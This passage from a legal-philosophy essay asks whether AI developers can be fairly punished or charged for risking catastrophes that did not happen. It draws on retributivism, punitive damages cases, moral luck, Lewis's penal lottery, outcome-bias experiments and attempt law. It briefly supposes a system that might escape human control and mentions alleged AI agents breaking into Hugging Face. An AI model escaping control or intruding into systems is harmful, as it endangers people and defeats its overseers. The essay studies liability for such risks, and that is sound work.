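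A retributivist should refuse to punish a developer that had a good reason for taking the risk or could not have known of the danger. Negligent developers are a harder case because the Code does allow punishment for negligence. But it requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, while Weil would impose the charge for an ordinary lapse or no lapse at all. In the passage that the Hawaii State Legislature quotes, the drafters defended punishing negligence mainly by arguing that the threat gives people another motive to take care. This deterrence argument does not show that a careless person deserves to suffer. So if the charge Weil designed is a punishment, the culpability objection succeeds against it, though not against a charge limited to proven recklessness.

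### Does blame rise with expected cost?

Now suppose the developer was reckless. Weil's formula treats a 0.2 percent chance of $1 trillion of harm as equivalent to $2 billion of certain harm. At the regulators' figure of $10 million a life, this equates a one in 500 chance of killing 100,000 people with certainly killing 200.

Most people would blame a developer more for releasing a system that it knew would kill 200 people than for taking a small chance of a much larger harm. The Code would also treat the first developer as more culpable, since it acts knowingly and the other is at most reckless. But blame does not depend only on state of mind. Markel (2009) points out in *Retributive Damages* that stealing $100 on purpose is not worse than recklessly killing someone. A retributivist can therefore agree that the size of the possible harm matters, and that risking 100,000 lives is worse than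 taking the same risk with one.

It is much less plausible that blame is proportional to probability multiplied by harm. With eight billion people alive, a one in a billion chance of human extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, or $80 million at $10 million per life. Someone who knowingly kills eight people is among the worst criminals, but someone who imposes that risk on everyone may have done nothing worse than run a slightly careless laboratory, and perhaps nothing wrong at all if the work was useful.

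A deterrence theorist can still reasonably count the $80 million. If each of the eight billion people alive took an independent risk of this size, extinction would be almost certain, so society has a reason to discourage even tiny risks when many people take them. But this does not make each of those people as blameworthy as someone who murders eight people.

Precautions also affect blame and expected cost differently. The developer that takes the $500 million precaution halves its charge, but its blame may fall by much more than half, perhaps to nothing, if it has now done all that anyone could reasonably ask. The adjustment for rare near misses is even harder to justify by what the developer deserves. It can raise the charge from $2 billion to $20 billion, but the rarity of such accidents does not make the developer's conduct ten times worse.

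These examples do not prove that $2 billion is always too much. If executives knowingly risked 100,000 lives to release a product a month earlier, a retributivist might think the sum too small and want them imprisoned. As a measure of desert, expected cost can be far too high or far too low.

### The $10 million award in TXO

American courts have nevertheless based punitive damages partly on harm that did not happen. In the US Supreme Court case *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), TXO, an oil and gas company, had agreed to pay Alliance 22 percent of the revenue from a tract of land. TXO then paid $6,000 for a worthless deed, used it to cast doubt on Alliance's ownership of the drilling rights, and tried to renegotiate the royalties. When that failed, TXO sued. Alliance's actual loss was the $19,000 it spent defending the lawsuit, but the jury added $10 million in punitive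 damages, 526 times as much, and the Court let the award stand.

Justice Stevens, who wrote the lead opinion, compared the award with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked. Alliance's side put that loss at between $5 million and $8.3 million. Stevens thought the award acceptable even if the potential loss was only $1 million, given TXO's bad faith, its similar frauds elsewhere and its wealth. He also quoted an example from West Virginia's highest court about a man who fires a gun wildly into a crowd and by chance breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. The state court thought a jury could award thousands of dollars against him.

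The gunman is a good model of a near miss, and the ratio in *TXO* is more than twice the 200 to 1 in Weil's clinical trial example. But Stevens counted Alliance's potential loss in full, rather than calculating an expected cost by reducing it for the chance that the scheme would fail. That method would give $1 trillion in the clinical trial example. Stevens used the potential loss to check whether the award was wildly out of line with the misconduct, not to set the amount.

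TXO also intended the harm. Justice Kennedy disagreed with Stevens's approach but voted to uphold the award, relying on the evidence of deliberate wrongdoing rather than the sums at stake. The West Virginia court had been more willing to punish mere foolishness. One of its categories of punitive damages cases was "really stupid defendants who could have caused a great deal of harm" but caused little. Two of its judges objected, preferring the traditional language of malice and recklessness. A retributivist should side with them, since stupidity alone seldom deserves a fine of millions of dollars.

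A ratio like TXO's would be harder to defend today, because a punitive award of ten or more times the compensation now generally violates due process, according to the law firm Proskauer.

### Markel's retributive damages

Dan Markel, a law professor at Florida State University, designed "retributive damages," a form of punitive damages based on what the defendant deserves. They are a civil fine that falls between compensation and criminal punishment. A legislature would create them, and a jury could impose them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice or recklessness. In *How Should Punitive Damages Work?*, Markel argues that defendants should get more procedural protection as sanctions become more severe, so someone facing this fine should have more than in an ordinary lawsuit but less than in a criminal trial.

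The jury would score the misconduct from 1 to 20, using published guidelines and examples. It could consider how much danger the defendant created, how well the defendant understood the danger, what reducing it would have cost, and whether the defendant tried to hide what had happened. A separate scale would convert the score into a share of the defendant's wealth. For an individual defendant, Markel suggests 1 percent for a score of 2 and 10 percent for a score of 20, but only as an illustration. He acknowledges that valuing a company is harder.

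On that scale, a developer worth $50 billion would pay $2 billion for a score of 8 and $5 billion for the worst possible conduct. Weil's basic charge is within Markel's range, but the $20 billion version is four times the maximum. A developer worth $500 billion would pay ten times as much under Markel's scale for the same conduct, because Markel thinks a fine has to be large enough for the defendant to feel condemned by it. Weil's charge would not rise with the developer's wealth, and it might fall, because a richer developer could pay for more of the catastrophe afterwards.

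Markel wants the award to reflect the harm the defendant threatened as well as the harm it caused. He quotes a case from the legal scholars Marc Galanter and David Luban in which someone throws a child from a skyscraper window and the child's suspenders catch on a flagpole. The child is hardly hurt, but the act is still appalling. Markel would also let private citizens sue when nobody had been injured, provided the government had the chance to bring the case first. A developer could then be punished without a near miss, which is one way to make punishment depend less on outcome luck.

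So Markel's theory can support punishing a developer for risking a catastrophe, but it does not support Weil's calculation. Markel separately provides for deterrence damages, which make up for the chance that a defendant will escape paying for a harm, but these would fall far short of replacing the risk charge. Under his model jury instructions, a 90 percent chance of escaping payment adds nine times the compensation, or $90 million in the clinical trial case. The instructions cover only the injuries of the people suing, a limit Markel takes from the *Philip Morris* decision.

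Krauss (2010), in *"Retributive Damages" and the Death of Private Ordering*, replied that using tort law for retribution pollutes it with the principles of public law. This objection is to Markel's use of tort suits, and a legislature could meet it by having a regulator impose the fine. It gives no reason to think that a reckless developer deserves less punishment.

### Encarnacion's Retributive Resilience

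Erik Encarnacion, in *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages*, focuses on the victim. His main example is Mohammed Saeed, a hotel employee whom a wealthy guest held hostage at gunpoint and forced to kiss his feet. A Texas jury awarded Saeed $1 million in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. Encarnacion thinks that treating someone with this sort of contempt implies that they are inferior, and that punitive damages respond to the insult by making the wrongdoer pay for the victim to end up better off than before. He calls this theory Retributive Resilience.

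Encarnacion requires ill will, in which he includes recklessness, and he wants the award to be proportionate to the gravity of the wrong. Under his theory, as under Colby's, the trial participants might deserve several times their compensation if the developer had treated them recklessly, but they would not deserve $20 million each for a danger that mostly threatened other people.

Encarnacion would allow a larger award on other grounds. Juries would set deterrence damages separately, and he does not object to the state taking them. Those damages could include a risk charge, but Retributive Resilience would then provide no argument for it.

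A retributivist therefore has good reason to support a fine for recklessly risking a catastrophe, provided that the amount depends on blame. In the clinical trial case, the state would have to prove that the developer knew its system might escape human control and released it without adequate reason. The jury would still need to know roughly how likely and how bad the catastrophe was, because both affect how wrong it was to take the risk. But the fine would not become ten times larger if the jury put the probability at 0.2 percent instead of 0.02 percent. The drawback is that a developer that reasonably believed its system was safe would owe nothing beyond compensation, however dangerous the system was. To influence that developer, a legislature would need a fee or compulsory insurance instead.

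## Moral luck and the catastrophe that did not occur

Many people would say that a developer who recklessly releases a dangerous system deserves less punishment if nothing terrible happens than if the release kills 100,000 people. Philosophers usually examine this reaction through a story about two drivers. In Cushman's version, from *Crime and punishment* (2008), Hal and Peter both drive home drunk and lose control on icy roads. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter between two and a half and 15 years in prison.

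Neither man controlled whether the girl would be there. They differ only in outcome luck, which is luck in how one's conduct turns out, not in one's character or circumstances.

### The control principle

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this puzzle famous in two papers in the 1970s. The puzzle depends on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, which says that we can morally judge people only for what depends on factors under their control. It follows that we should not judge two people differently if they differ only in things that neither could control. The principle explains why you stop blaming a woman for treading on your toes when you learn that someone pushed her. But it also implies that Peter is no more to blame than Hal, which the law seems to contradict.

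If the principle is right and outcomes do not affect blame, the lucky developer loses its main defence, because it is as blameworthy as a developer that caused a disaster after taking the same risk with the same knowledge and for the same reasons. Most people would accept severe punishment for the second developer, so they could not excuse the first just because nothing happened. If the principle is wrong, the lucky developer deserves less than the unlucky one, though it may still deserve something, as Hal does.

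A developer that avoids a catastrophe by watching its system closely and shutting it down in time deserves credit, because it controlled the outcome rather than getting lucky. If OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only from the victim, as California's Attorney General alleges, its monitoring did little to keep the agents from doing more damage before then.

### Arguments for equal blame

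In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor discuss two drunk drivers who both run a red light. Arnold gets home safely and Brian kills a pedestrian. Enoch and Marmor conclude that blame depends on what a driver could have foreseen when he set off, which was the same for both men. They accept that Brian's drive was a worse event, but only in the sense that an earthquake is worse when it kills more people, which doesn't involve blame. Nor does causing the death show that Brian is to blame for it, because people are not to blame for everything their actions bring about. If the pedestrian had been about to discover a cure for AIDS, Brian would have prevented the cure, but hardly anyone would hold him morally responsible for the millions of deaths that followed.

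Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan built a theory of criminal law on a similar idea in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), which Walen praised as visionary in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck* (2010). They argue that what a person deserves depends on the risks he believed he was imposing and his reasons for imposing them, not on whether harm results. A court could apply this test to a developer without waiting for a catastrophe, and a developer could fail it even if its system, unknown to anyone, was never capable of causing one. But Alexander and Ferzan also deny that people deserve punishment for risks they failed to notice. Their theory therefore answers the objection about luck only for reckless developers, and it counts against Weil's plan to punish merely negligent ones.

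Anyone who defends equal blame has to explain why Peter seems so much worse than Hal. One explanation is that we rarely know exactly how careless someone was, and an accident is some evidence of greater carelessness. This is reasonable for drivers, but the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence that an AI developer was careful. Suppose a jury thinks a system was equally likely to have carried a 0.2 percent or a 0.02 percent risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would be ten times as likely under the higher figure, so it would raise the jury's confidence in that figure from 50 to about 91 percent. The absence of a catastrophe was nearly certain under either figure, so it would lower the jury's confidence in the higher one from 50 percent by less than 0.05 percentage points.

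Equal blame need not mean equal punishment. Enoch and Marmor distinguish how blameworthy someone is from how others should react, which can also depend on deterrence, the burdens of punishing and what officials can prove. They think such considerations might justify punishing Brian more than Arnold. The philosopher Henning Jensen gave one such reason. He argued that everybody takes some risks and that blaming people for all of them would set a standard nobody could live by, so it makes sense to concentrate on those who cause harm. This is sensible for millions of drivers who occasionally lose concentration, but much less persuasive for a handful of companies that can spend months deciding whether to release a system.

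In *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, Enoch later argued for the stricter position that if there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either. Deterrence also gives little reason to punish the lucky developer less. Punishment has to deter the decision to release the system, because developers do not separately decide whether it will cause harm.

### If outcomes do affect blame

Nagel noticed that luck affects far more than outcomes. Some Germans who collaborated with the Nazis might have led blameless lives if their employers had sent them to Argentina in 1929. People do not choose the genes and upbringing that shape their characters either. If we could judge people only for what was wholly within their control, we might not be able to judge them for anything.

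The legal philosopher Michael Moore uses this problem to defend outcome luck. We hold people responsible for choices that luck helped to produce, so he thinks luck is no reason to ignore the results of those choices. He also argues that Peter ought to feel guiltier than Hal, and that once we accept this, we have no good reason to deny that Peter is guiltier.

Moore's first argument works against anyone who applies the control principle without limits, but a defender of equal blame can reply that outcome luck is a special case. The collaborator and the man in Argentina acted differently, however similar they were to begin with, whereas Hal and Peter did the same thing in the same frame of mind and only the outcomes differed. This seems a good reason to treat outcome luck separately, even if nobody can explain exactly how much luck is compatible with responsibility.

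Even if Moore is right, a lucky developer would still deserve some punishment. He believes that a culpable choice deserves punishment by itself and that causing harm adds to it. He gives no formula for how much harm adds, and it could be a lot. If the law reduced a developer's punishment as steeply as it reduces Hal's, a $2 billion charge might shrink to a token fine, but a smaller reduction would leave a serious penalty.

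The philosopher Michael Zimmerman explains the difference between the drivers without reducing Hal's blame. In his view, Peter is responsible for more things than Hal, because he caused a death, but he is not responsible to a greater degree. Likewise, a developer whose system killed 100,000 people would be responsible for more than one whose system, by luck, killed no one, but both could be equally blameworthy.

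Susan Wolf takes a middle position. She agrees that the two drivers are equally blameworthy, but she thinks the one who killed the girl should respond differently. A decent person would feel a special connection to her death and want to do something for her family. Wolf describes this as a virtue without a name, a readiness to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what justice demands. It resembles generosity, so a court could not reasonably order it. After a near miss that injured people, a developer with this virtue might offer them more than it legally owed. The catastrophe that did not occur would leave it no consequences to take responsibility for, but Wolf's view of blame would not excuse it for taking the risk.

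### Small lapses and ruinous debts

Luck matters even more in tort law, where a careless driver who hits nobody owes nothing. Herstein's *Legal Luck* uses the term for cases in which someone's legal position depends on facts outside their control. In a well-known example from a 1995 essay by Jeremy Waldron, two drivers, Fate and Fortune, each glance for a moment at a sale advertised in a shop window. Nothing happens to Fortune, but Fate hits a motorcyclist named Hurt, who will need a wheelchair for life and sues for $5 million. Waldron found it hard to see how a few seconds' inattention could justify such a debt when Fortune, who was just as careless, pays nothing. Hurt needs the money, but it could come from a public fund, such as New Zealand's accident compensation scheme.

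Waldron's complaint has less force when a developer knowingly releases a dangerous system after months of discussion, since that is a much greater fault than glancing at a shop window. It is stronger against the version of Weil's charge that covers ordinary negligence. An engineer who sets up a test environment incorrectly might cost the company $20 billion, while a rival's engineer makes the same mistake without consequence. Charging every developer $2 billion for the same risk would remove that difference, but the sum could still be far more than a small mistake deserves.

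Goldberg and Zipursky reject the idea that luck makes tort law unfair. *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* (Zipursky, 2008) explains why by distinguishing how much fault a person's conduct expresses from whether an event counts as something the person did. Fate and Fortune are equally at fault, but Fate injured Hurt and Fortune injured nobody. Since a lawsuit lets an injured person act against whoever injured him, it makes sense that only Fate has to face one.

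This convincingly explains why Fortune owes Hurt nothing, but it is less convincing about why Fate should bear the whole loss if a public fund could look after Hurt just as well. For the developer in Weil's clinical trial, Zipursky's distinction, like corrective justice, supports compensation but not the risk charge, and it leaves the state free to punish the release of a dangerous system. Zipursky also points out that even if a completed crime makes someone liable to a heavier punishment than an attempt, officials do not always have to impose it.

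### Lewis's penal lottery

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis looked for a way to defend lighter punishment for lucky offenders while accepting that they are as guilty as unlucky ones. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, intending to kill, but only Dee hits. Lewis imagines a court that sentences each of them to a risk of death equal to the risk he imposed on his victim. A man whose shot had an 80 percent chance of killing draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and dies if he draws a short one.

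Lewis then changes this lottery one step at a time. An official draws the straws before the trial. The winners get a short prison sentence, so that people still take the verdict seriously. Next, the official replaces the straws with an exact re-enactment of the shooting, and the offender loses if the stand-in victim dies. In the last step, the original shooting serves as its own re-enactment. Dee's victim died, so Dee loses and is executed, while Dum gets a short prison sentence. This is how a legal system with the death penalty already treats murder and attempted murder. Lewis argues that none of the steps makes the system less just, so ordinary law is as fair as the lottery with straws and gives Dee and Dum the same sentence, a gamble at the same odds.

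It is unclear whether punishment by lottery is fair enough. Armies once punished mutinous regiments by executing one soldier in ten. Lewis observed in favour of such lotteries that people often accept drawing lots as equal treatment when they have to hand out a burden they can't divide. But equally guilty people seem to deserve equal suffering, and a lottery doesn't give them that. Lewis thought the defender of the lottery was winning the argument, but he suspected that the lottery was unjust.

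For a developer that imposes a 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, Lewis's lottery would need 1,000 straws, two of them short, and a loser would owe $1 trillion. On paper the expected penalty is $2 billion, the same as if a regulator charged every such developer $2 billion. The schemes differ greatly in practice, as they would for a developer worth $50 billion:

| What triggers payment | Chance of paying | Amount owed | Developer's expected loss |
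|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe | 0.2% | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| A near miss, if one deployment in ten has one | 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| The deployment itself | 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion |

A flat charge has one clear moral advantage, which is that money is easy to divide, so there is no need to draw lots. But the regulator has to estimate the risk of every deployment. When the crime serves as its own lottery, nobody has to estimate the risk, because the offender's chance of losing automatically equals the victim's chance of dying. Lewis considered this one of the main attractions of the existing practice, and it is lost once the penalty depends on anything other than the catastrophe.

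Weil's charge is also a kind of penal lottery, in which a developer draws the short straw if a near miss occurs. People who accept Lewis's defence of the ordinary law cannot reject the charge merely because equally reckless developers would pay different amounts, but they can ask whether the odds are fair. Lewis gives equally dangerous offenders the same chance of drawing a short straw, whereas two developers that impose the same risk of catastrophe may have very different chances of a near miss. Lewis's offenders have also knowingly and wrongfully put someone in danger, and Weil would not require a plaintiff to prove that a developer had done so.

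If the catastrophe is human extinction, the usual lottery cannot work, because nobody would be left to punish the loser. Courts could only ever punish developers who were lucky enough not to cause it, so a law that spared lucky developers would punish nobody for risking extinction.

Lewis mentions in a footnote that the lottery could run in reverse, so that the offender loses if the victim survives. He had in mind cases where the odds are even, or where nobody minds whether the offender's risk matches the victim's. For extinction, the reversed lottery is the only one a court could carry out. With a 0.2 percent risk, the developer would have a 99.8 percent chance of paying, and a charge of about $2.004 billion would give an expected cost of $2 billion. This is almost the same as charging every developer at the outset.

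None of this refutes Moore, since the survivors' good luck might still reduce what a developer deserves. But the developer cannot complain of being treated as harshly as someone who destroyed the world, because nobody will ever punish such a person.

### How people judge lucky and unlucky agents

Philosophers on both sides rely on intuitions about cases like Hal and Peter, and psychologists have tested how widely people share them. Cushman's first three experiments had 1,120 online participants, who each read eight short stories. In one, Jenny welds metal that her partner is holding. Versions of this story differed in whether she wanted to burn him, whether she expected to, and whether he was burned. Each participant read one version of each story and rated it on a seven-point scale. The outcome explained 3 percent of the variation in ratings of how wrong the behaviour was, but 22 percent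 for how much blame the person deserved and 20 percent for how much punishment.

Cushman also tested stories in which Jenny's partner let go of her piece of metal but burned himself on another. When Jenny had tried to burn him, participants blamed her less in this version than when nobody was hurt. They seem to have looked for whoever caused the harm and judged Jenny more leniently because she had not. People might likewise blame a reckless AI developer less if a rival's system caused a disaster first, although the developer's own conduct would be no better.

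People in these experiments never compared a lucky and an unlucky person in the same situation. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, tested this comparison. Two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna returns to find her son drowned, and Beth finds hers standing where she left him. In one group, 196 Americans each read about one mother, while another 95 read about both. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, did the same with a farmer who spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings. In one version there is no flood, and in the other a flood kills a worker and two children. Here, 169 people each judged one version and 84 judged both.

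The table gives the size of the outcome's effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Story and judgment | Effect when judged singly | Effect side by side | Share judging both alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bath: blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Bath: punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |
| Flood: blame | 0.70 | 0.49 | over 60% |
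| Flood: punishment | 1.18 | 0.63 | 49% |

Most people who saw both cases blamed the two women equally, but about a third of participants in the bath study and half in the flood study wanted to punish them differently. Kneer and Machery found a similar pattern with a toymaker who does not test his paint for lead. Of the 320 people who saw both outcomes, 83 percent blamed the lucky and unlucky toymakers equally, but only 55 percent gave them the same punishment.

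The seriousness of the harm may affect whether people think both agents deserve the same punishment. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, where the harm was to plants instead of people, 59 percent of participants completely agreed that they did, compared with 32 percent in Kneer and Machery's bath study. If worse outcomes make people less willing to punish equally, they might punish a developer that caused 100,000 deaths much more severely than one that only risked them. Participants in these studies did not judge companies or risks on that scale.

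Hindsight explains much of the effect when people judge cases one at a time. In another study, Kneer and Machery asked 566 participants how likely an accident had been. Those who read that the boy drowned put the chance at 59 percent on average, and those who read that he was safe put it at 47 percent. People who learn of a bad outcome think it was more likely, and therefore judge the person more negligent. But *Mental states*, a 2026 review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, concludes that bad outcomes can also affect judgments directly, especially judgments about punishment.

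These findings weaken one argument for outcome luck. If most people blame the lucky and the unlucky equally once they compare them, Moore cannot rely on a shared intuition that the unlucky are more to blame. The results on punishment give him more support, because many people still want different punishments even when they see that only luck separates the cases. They may believe that harm increases what someone deserves, or they may be considering deterrence or normal legal practice. The ratings do not distinguish these reasons, and a majority can be wrong about justice.

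The experiments are more useful for predicting what juries will do. Jurors normally hear one case, like the people who read about only Anna or only Beth. In a near-miss trial, the injuries might make a catastrophe look more foreseeable than it was, or the fact that everyone survived might make it look less likely. Lawmakers could reduce the influence of luck by giving jurors examples of other developers to compare, as Markel's published guidelines would. Kneer and Skoczeń, who ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants, found that the best remedy for hindsight bias was to have an expert state how likely the harm was before the event. An expert could estimate this for a river with flood records, but could not give a jury a comparably reliable figure for an AI catastrophe.

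## How criminal law grades attempts against completed crimes

Most legal systems treat attempting a crime as a crime, so courts regularly punish people for harm that did not happen. A gunman who fires at someone and misses is guilty of attempted murder, even if his target never notices. Attempt law looks like a precedent for punishing an AI developer whose system could have caused a catastrophe but didn't. The strength of that precedent depends on what prosecutors must prove and on how legislatures set sentences for attempts relative to completed crimes.

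### What makes an attempt

An attempt consists of a state of mind and an act. California's penal code, as reproduced by Fresno State, requires "a specific intent to commit the crime" and "a direct but ineffectual act" toward committing it. English law requires intent and an act that is "more than merely preparatory" (the statute's words, quoted in Duff's *Criminal Attempts*). The Model Penal Code requires a "substantial step."

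Legal tests for when preparation becomes an attempt are vague. Cahill (2007), in *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and the Design of Criminal Law*, imagines a man who plans to drive to a woman's apartment and murder her. He might become guilty of attempted murder when he loads the gun at home, when he gets into his car, or when he gets out at her building with the gun in his pocket. Once he has fired at her, it no longer matters when the attempt began, because he has taken every step he planned. A developer that has released a dangerous system has also finished acting, so the difficult question is what it intended.

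An attempt can be a crime even if the harm was impossible. *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw* (Kadish, 1994) describes Professor Moriarty shooting at the shadow of a paper cutout that he mistakes for Sherlock Holmes. Courts used to acquit people in such cases. In 1955 a Missouri court let off hunters who had shot at a dummy deer out of season, reasoning that they had not attempted to take a deer. Britain's Parliament abolished this defence in 1981. The House of Lords allowed it anyway in 1985, then reversed itself a year later after a scathing article by the legal scholar Glanville Williams. Most jurisdictions would now convict Moriarty. A similar rule could cover a developer who feared a catastrophe that its system was never capable of causing.

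### Three grading rules

Section 5.05 of the Model Penal Code grades an attempt the same as the completed offence, except that an attempt at a first-degree felony, the most serious class, counts as a second-degree felony. Section 664 of the California Penal Code generally sets the prison term for an attempt at half that for the completed crime and limits any fine to half the maximum. In England and Wales, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* generally allows the same maximum penalty for an attempt as for the completed crime.

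The table applies these rules to a crime that carries five years in prison, and then to Dum, the man in Lewis's penal lottery who shoots at an enemy and misses. It assumes that Dum planned the killing.

| System | Attempt at a five-year crime | Heaviest sentence if Dum had killed | Dum's sentence for missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Up to 5 years | Life, or death in states that keep it | Ordinarily up to 10 years |
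| California | 2½ years | Death | Life, with the possibility of parole |
| England and Wales | Up to 5 years | Life, which is mandatory | Up to life |

The Code treats most attempts as severely as completed crimes, but it is the most lenient of the three toward Dum. California halves the sentence for most attempts, but not for attempted premeditated murder. If Dum had fired on impulse, he would face five, seven or nine years there. An English judge may give Dum a life sentence but does not have to, and *Criminal Attempts* notes that Dum would probably get a lighter sentence than a successful murderer. So the outcome can affect the sentence even when the maximum is the same.

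Kadish gives an example of how much punishment can depend on the outcome. A man stabbed his son in anger and received a two-year sentence for aggravated battery, which Kadish treats as attempted murder to keep the example simple. He got parole after several months. Three months later the son died, having been in hospital since the attack. The prosecutor then charged the father with murder, which carried life imprisonment or death, although he had done nothing more to make his crime worse.

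### Reasons for a discount

The philosopher Michael Davis defends lighter punishment for attempts. As Kadish explains the argument, a criminal takes an unfair advantage over people who restrain themselves, and punishment cancels that advantage. Davis measures the advantage by imagining an auction of licences to break the law. People would bid less for a licence to try and fail than for a licence to succeed, so someone who fails has taken a smaller advantage and deserves less punishment.

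Kadish accepts that the idea of an offender gaining an advantage over other people fits tax evasion, or a company that cheats to win a contract. But people who read about a child abduction are horrified by what happened to the child, and do not feel that the kidnapper has gained an advantage over them.

Davis's starting point suits AI developers better than it suits kidnappers, because a developer that skips the $500 million precaution in the earlier example gains an advantage over rivals that pay for it. But his argument for a discount does not apply to developers. Dum's licence would be cheap because he did not get what he wanted, whereas a developer whose system causes no catastrophe has got everything it wanted. The auction would not produce Weil's figures either, because no developer would bid more than $500 million for permission to skip the precaution, even though skipping it adds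 $1 billion of expected harm.

Another reason for punishing attempts less severely is to encourage offenders to stop. Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century Italian penal reformer, favoured lighter punishment for this reason. Kadish replies that it comes too late for someone who has already fired, and that people who have gone far enough to be guilty of an attempt seldom change their minds. Reducing a sentence from six years to three would hardly persuade them. If the aim were to get offenders to stop, the law could excuse those who gave up voluntarily, but only a minority of jurisdictions do so.

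Beccaria's argument is stronger for AI, because a developer can often withdraw a system after releasing it, and its executives may have months to decide. A lower penalty for withdrawing a dangerous system would give them a reason to do so. But only developers that withdraw should get the lower penalty, not those that left a system running and happened to cause no harm.

Public feeling also favours punishing attempts less. Adam Smith wrote that "the joy of our deliverance" softens our anger at someone who tried to do harm and failed. He thought that person as culpable as one who succeeded, and called the difference in our feelings an irregularity. The Model Penal Code's commentary, which Cahill quotes, also questions the logic of grading homicide by results, but attributes the practice partly to a "deeply rooted conviction" among the public. Such feelings give legislators a reason to be careful,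 since people may lose respect for laws they find unjust, but they are weaker evidence of what an offender deserves when an attempt fails.

### Reasons for equal punishment

The English legal scholar Andrew Ashworth argues that a rational system for judging behaviour should attend to "choice, not chance" (quoted in Cahill). This is the control principle applied to sentencing. Kadish agrees, and compares the discount for attempts to an imaginary law that halves the punishment for any crime committed on the night of a half-moon. He thinks that whether a victim happens to have a good surgeon has no more bearing on how dangerous or guilty the offender is than the phase of the moon does. Legislatures could equalize punishment by reducing sentences for completed crimes instead of lengthening those for attempts.

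A better practical argument for the discount is that people who set out to commit a crime expect to succeed. If the penalty for success does not deter them, an equal penalty for failure probably won't either, so the state can punish failures less without losing much deterrence. Kadish sees some merit in this argument, though it doesn't hold where failing makes arrest more likely. For example, a successful bribe usually goes undetected, but one offered to an undercover officer is detected.

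He also points out that the argument does not work for people who merely take risks, since they do not expect the harm to happen. So even someone who accepts a lighter punishment for Dum because of deterrence has little reason to accept one for an AI developer.

Kadish nevertheless does not demand immediate reform. Few legislatures adopted even the Code's partial move toward equal punishment, and he thinks the law should depart only so far from deeply held moral intuitions. That caution supports keeping lighter punishment for attempts where it already exists, but it isn't a moral argument for it.

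### The missing intention

Attempt law is hard to use against AI developers mainly because they do not intend a catastrophe. The Model Penal Code does not always require intention. Under the Code, a man who tries to set off a bomb to destroy a building, believing that the people inside will die, is guilty of attempted murder even if the bomb is defective and he has no wish to kill them. If he only suspects that someone may be inside, he is at most reckless, and most American courts would not convict him of an attempt. English law generally requires an intention to bring about the harmful result, even when recklessness is enough for the completed crime.

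Dressler's *§ 27.05 Mens Rea of Criminal Attempts* describes a woman who blindfolds herself and fires into a room she knows is occupied. She may be guilty of murder if she kills someone, but if she hits nobody, almost no jurisdiction would convict her of attempted murder, though she may have committed a lesser crime of endangerment. So a reckless person who causes no harm usually isn't liable for attempt. *Harm and Justification in Negligence* (2003) similarly observes that criminal law distinguishes harmful from harmless negligence more sharply than it does harmful from harmless intentional wrongs.

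Cahill argues that attempt should cover recklessness. Otherwise, someone who recklessly creates a 20 percent chance of death and kills a person is guilty of homicide, while someone who recklessly creates a 75 percent chance and kills no one is guilty of neither homicide nor attempt. He also thinks the line between knowing that people will die and knowing that they may die is too unclear to matter so much. That point is persuasive at 75 percent but much less so at 0.2 percent, because a developer taking that chance is far from certain that anyone will die.

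Cahill also makes an argument that does not depend on high probabilities. Reckless attempts sound odd because "attempt" means trying, but a legislature could fix this by calling the offence something like "risking harm." The legal philosopher Antony Duff thinks trying to harm and risking harm differ in more than name. He contrasts a hunter who shoots at what is probably a deer but may be a person with someone who dynamites a building despite knowing that neighbours may die. If the hunter's target is a person, she can say "you tried to kill me," whereas the neighbours can say at most "you might have killed me." Duff would convict the hunter of attempted manslaughter if the person survived, but not the dynamiter, even if the dynamiter had created the greater risk.

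Cahill says he does not share this intuition, and the hunter is an odd person to single out, since he was trying to kill a deer. Still, Duff's distinction between attacking people and endangering them identifies a real difference between Dum and an AI developer. The developer resembles the dynamiter, which suggests that prosecutors need a different offence, though it does not make the developer's conduct innocent or even less serious than an attack.

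Colorado comes closest to providing a precedent. When Cahill wrote, it was the only American state that recognized attempted reckless homicide. He found 16 appellate opinions involving convictions for this crime or for attempted murder through extreme indifference to life. Ten of the cases were shootings, and in all 16 the defendant had already completed the dangerous act. Releasing an AI system is very different from firing a gun at someone, but the same principle might cover a developer that recklessly risked killing people. It would not cover a merely negligent developer, because Colorado's courts have rejected attempted negligent homicide, as the casebook publisher H2O notes. Even the broadest American version of attempt therefore does not support Weil's plan to charge developers without proof of recklessness.

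### Does punishment require harm?

Attempt law is still a good answer to the claim that the state may never punish a person who has harmed nobody. *Punishment for criminal attempts* lists several other crimes that require no injured victim, including conspiracy, solicitation, forgery and the possession offences. Someone who thinks a developer must not be punished because no harm occurred would have to object to these laws as well, or explain why AI is different.

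One possible explanation is that attempts do cause harm. Dressler's *§ 27.03 The Role of "Social Harm" in an Attempt* suggests that a person who comes close to breaking one of society's basic rules "tears the fabric of society, if only slightly." But if this counts as harm, recklessly endangering thousands of people would seem to cause it too. A requirement of harm would then be too easy to meet to give the developer much protection.

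The law punishes recklessness through endangerment offences even when no harm results, which refutes the more careful objection that punishment requires either harm or an intention to cause it. Attempt law is consistent with that objection, because Dum meant to kill.

### Why attempt law does not produce an expected-cost charge

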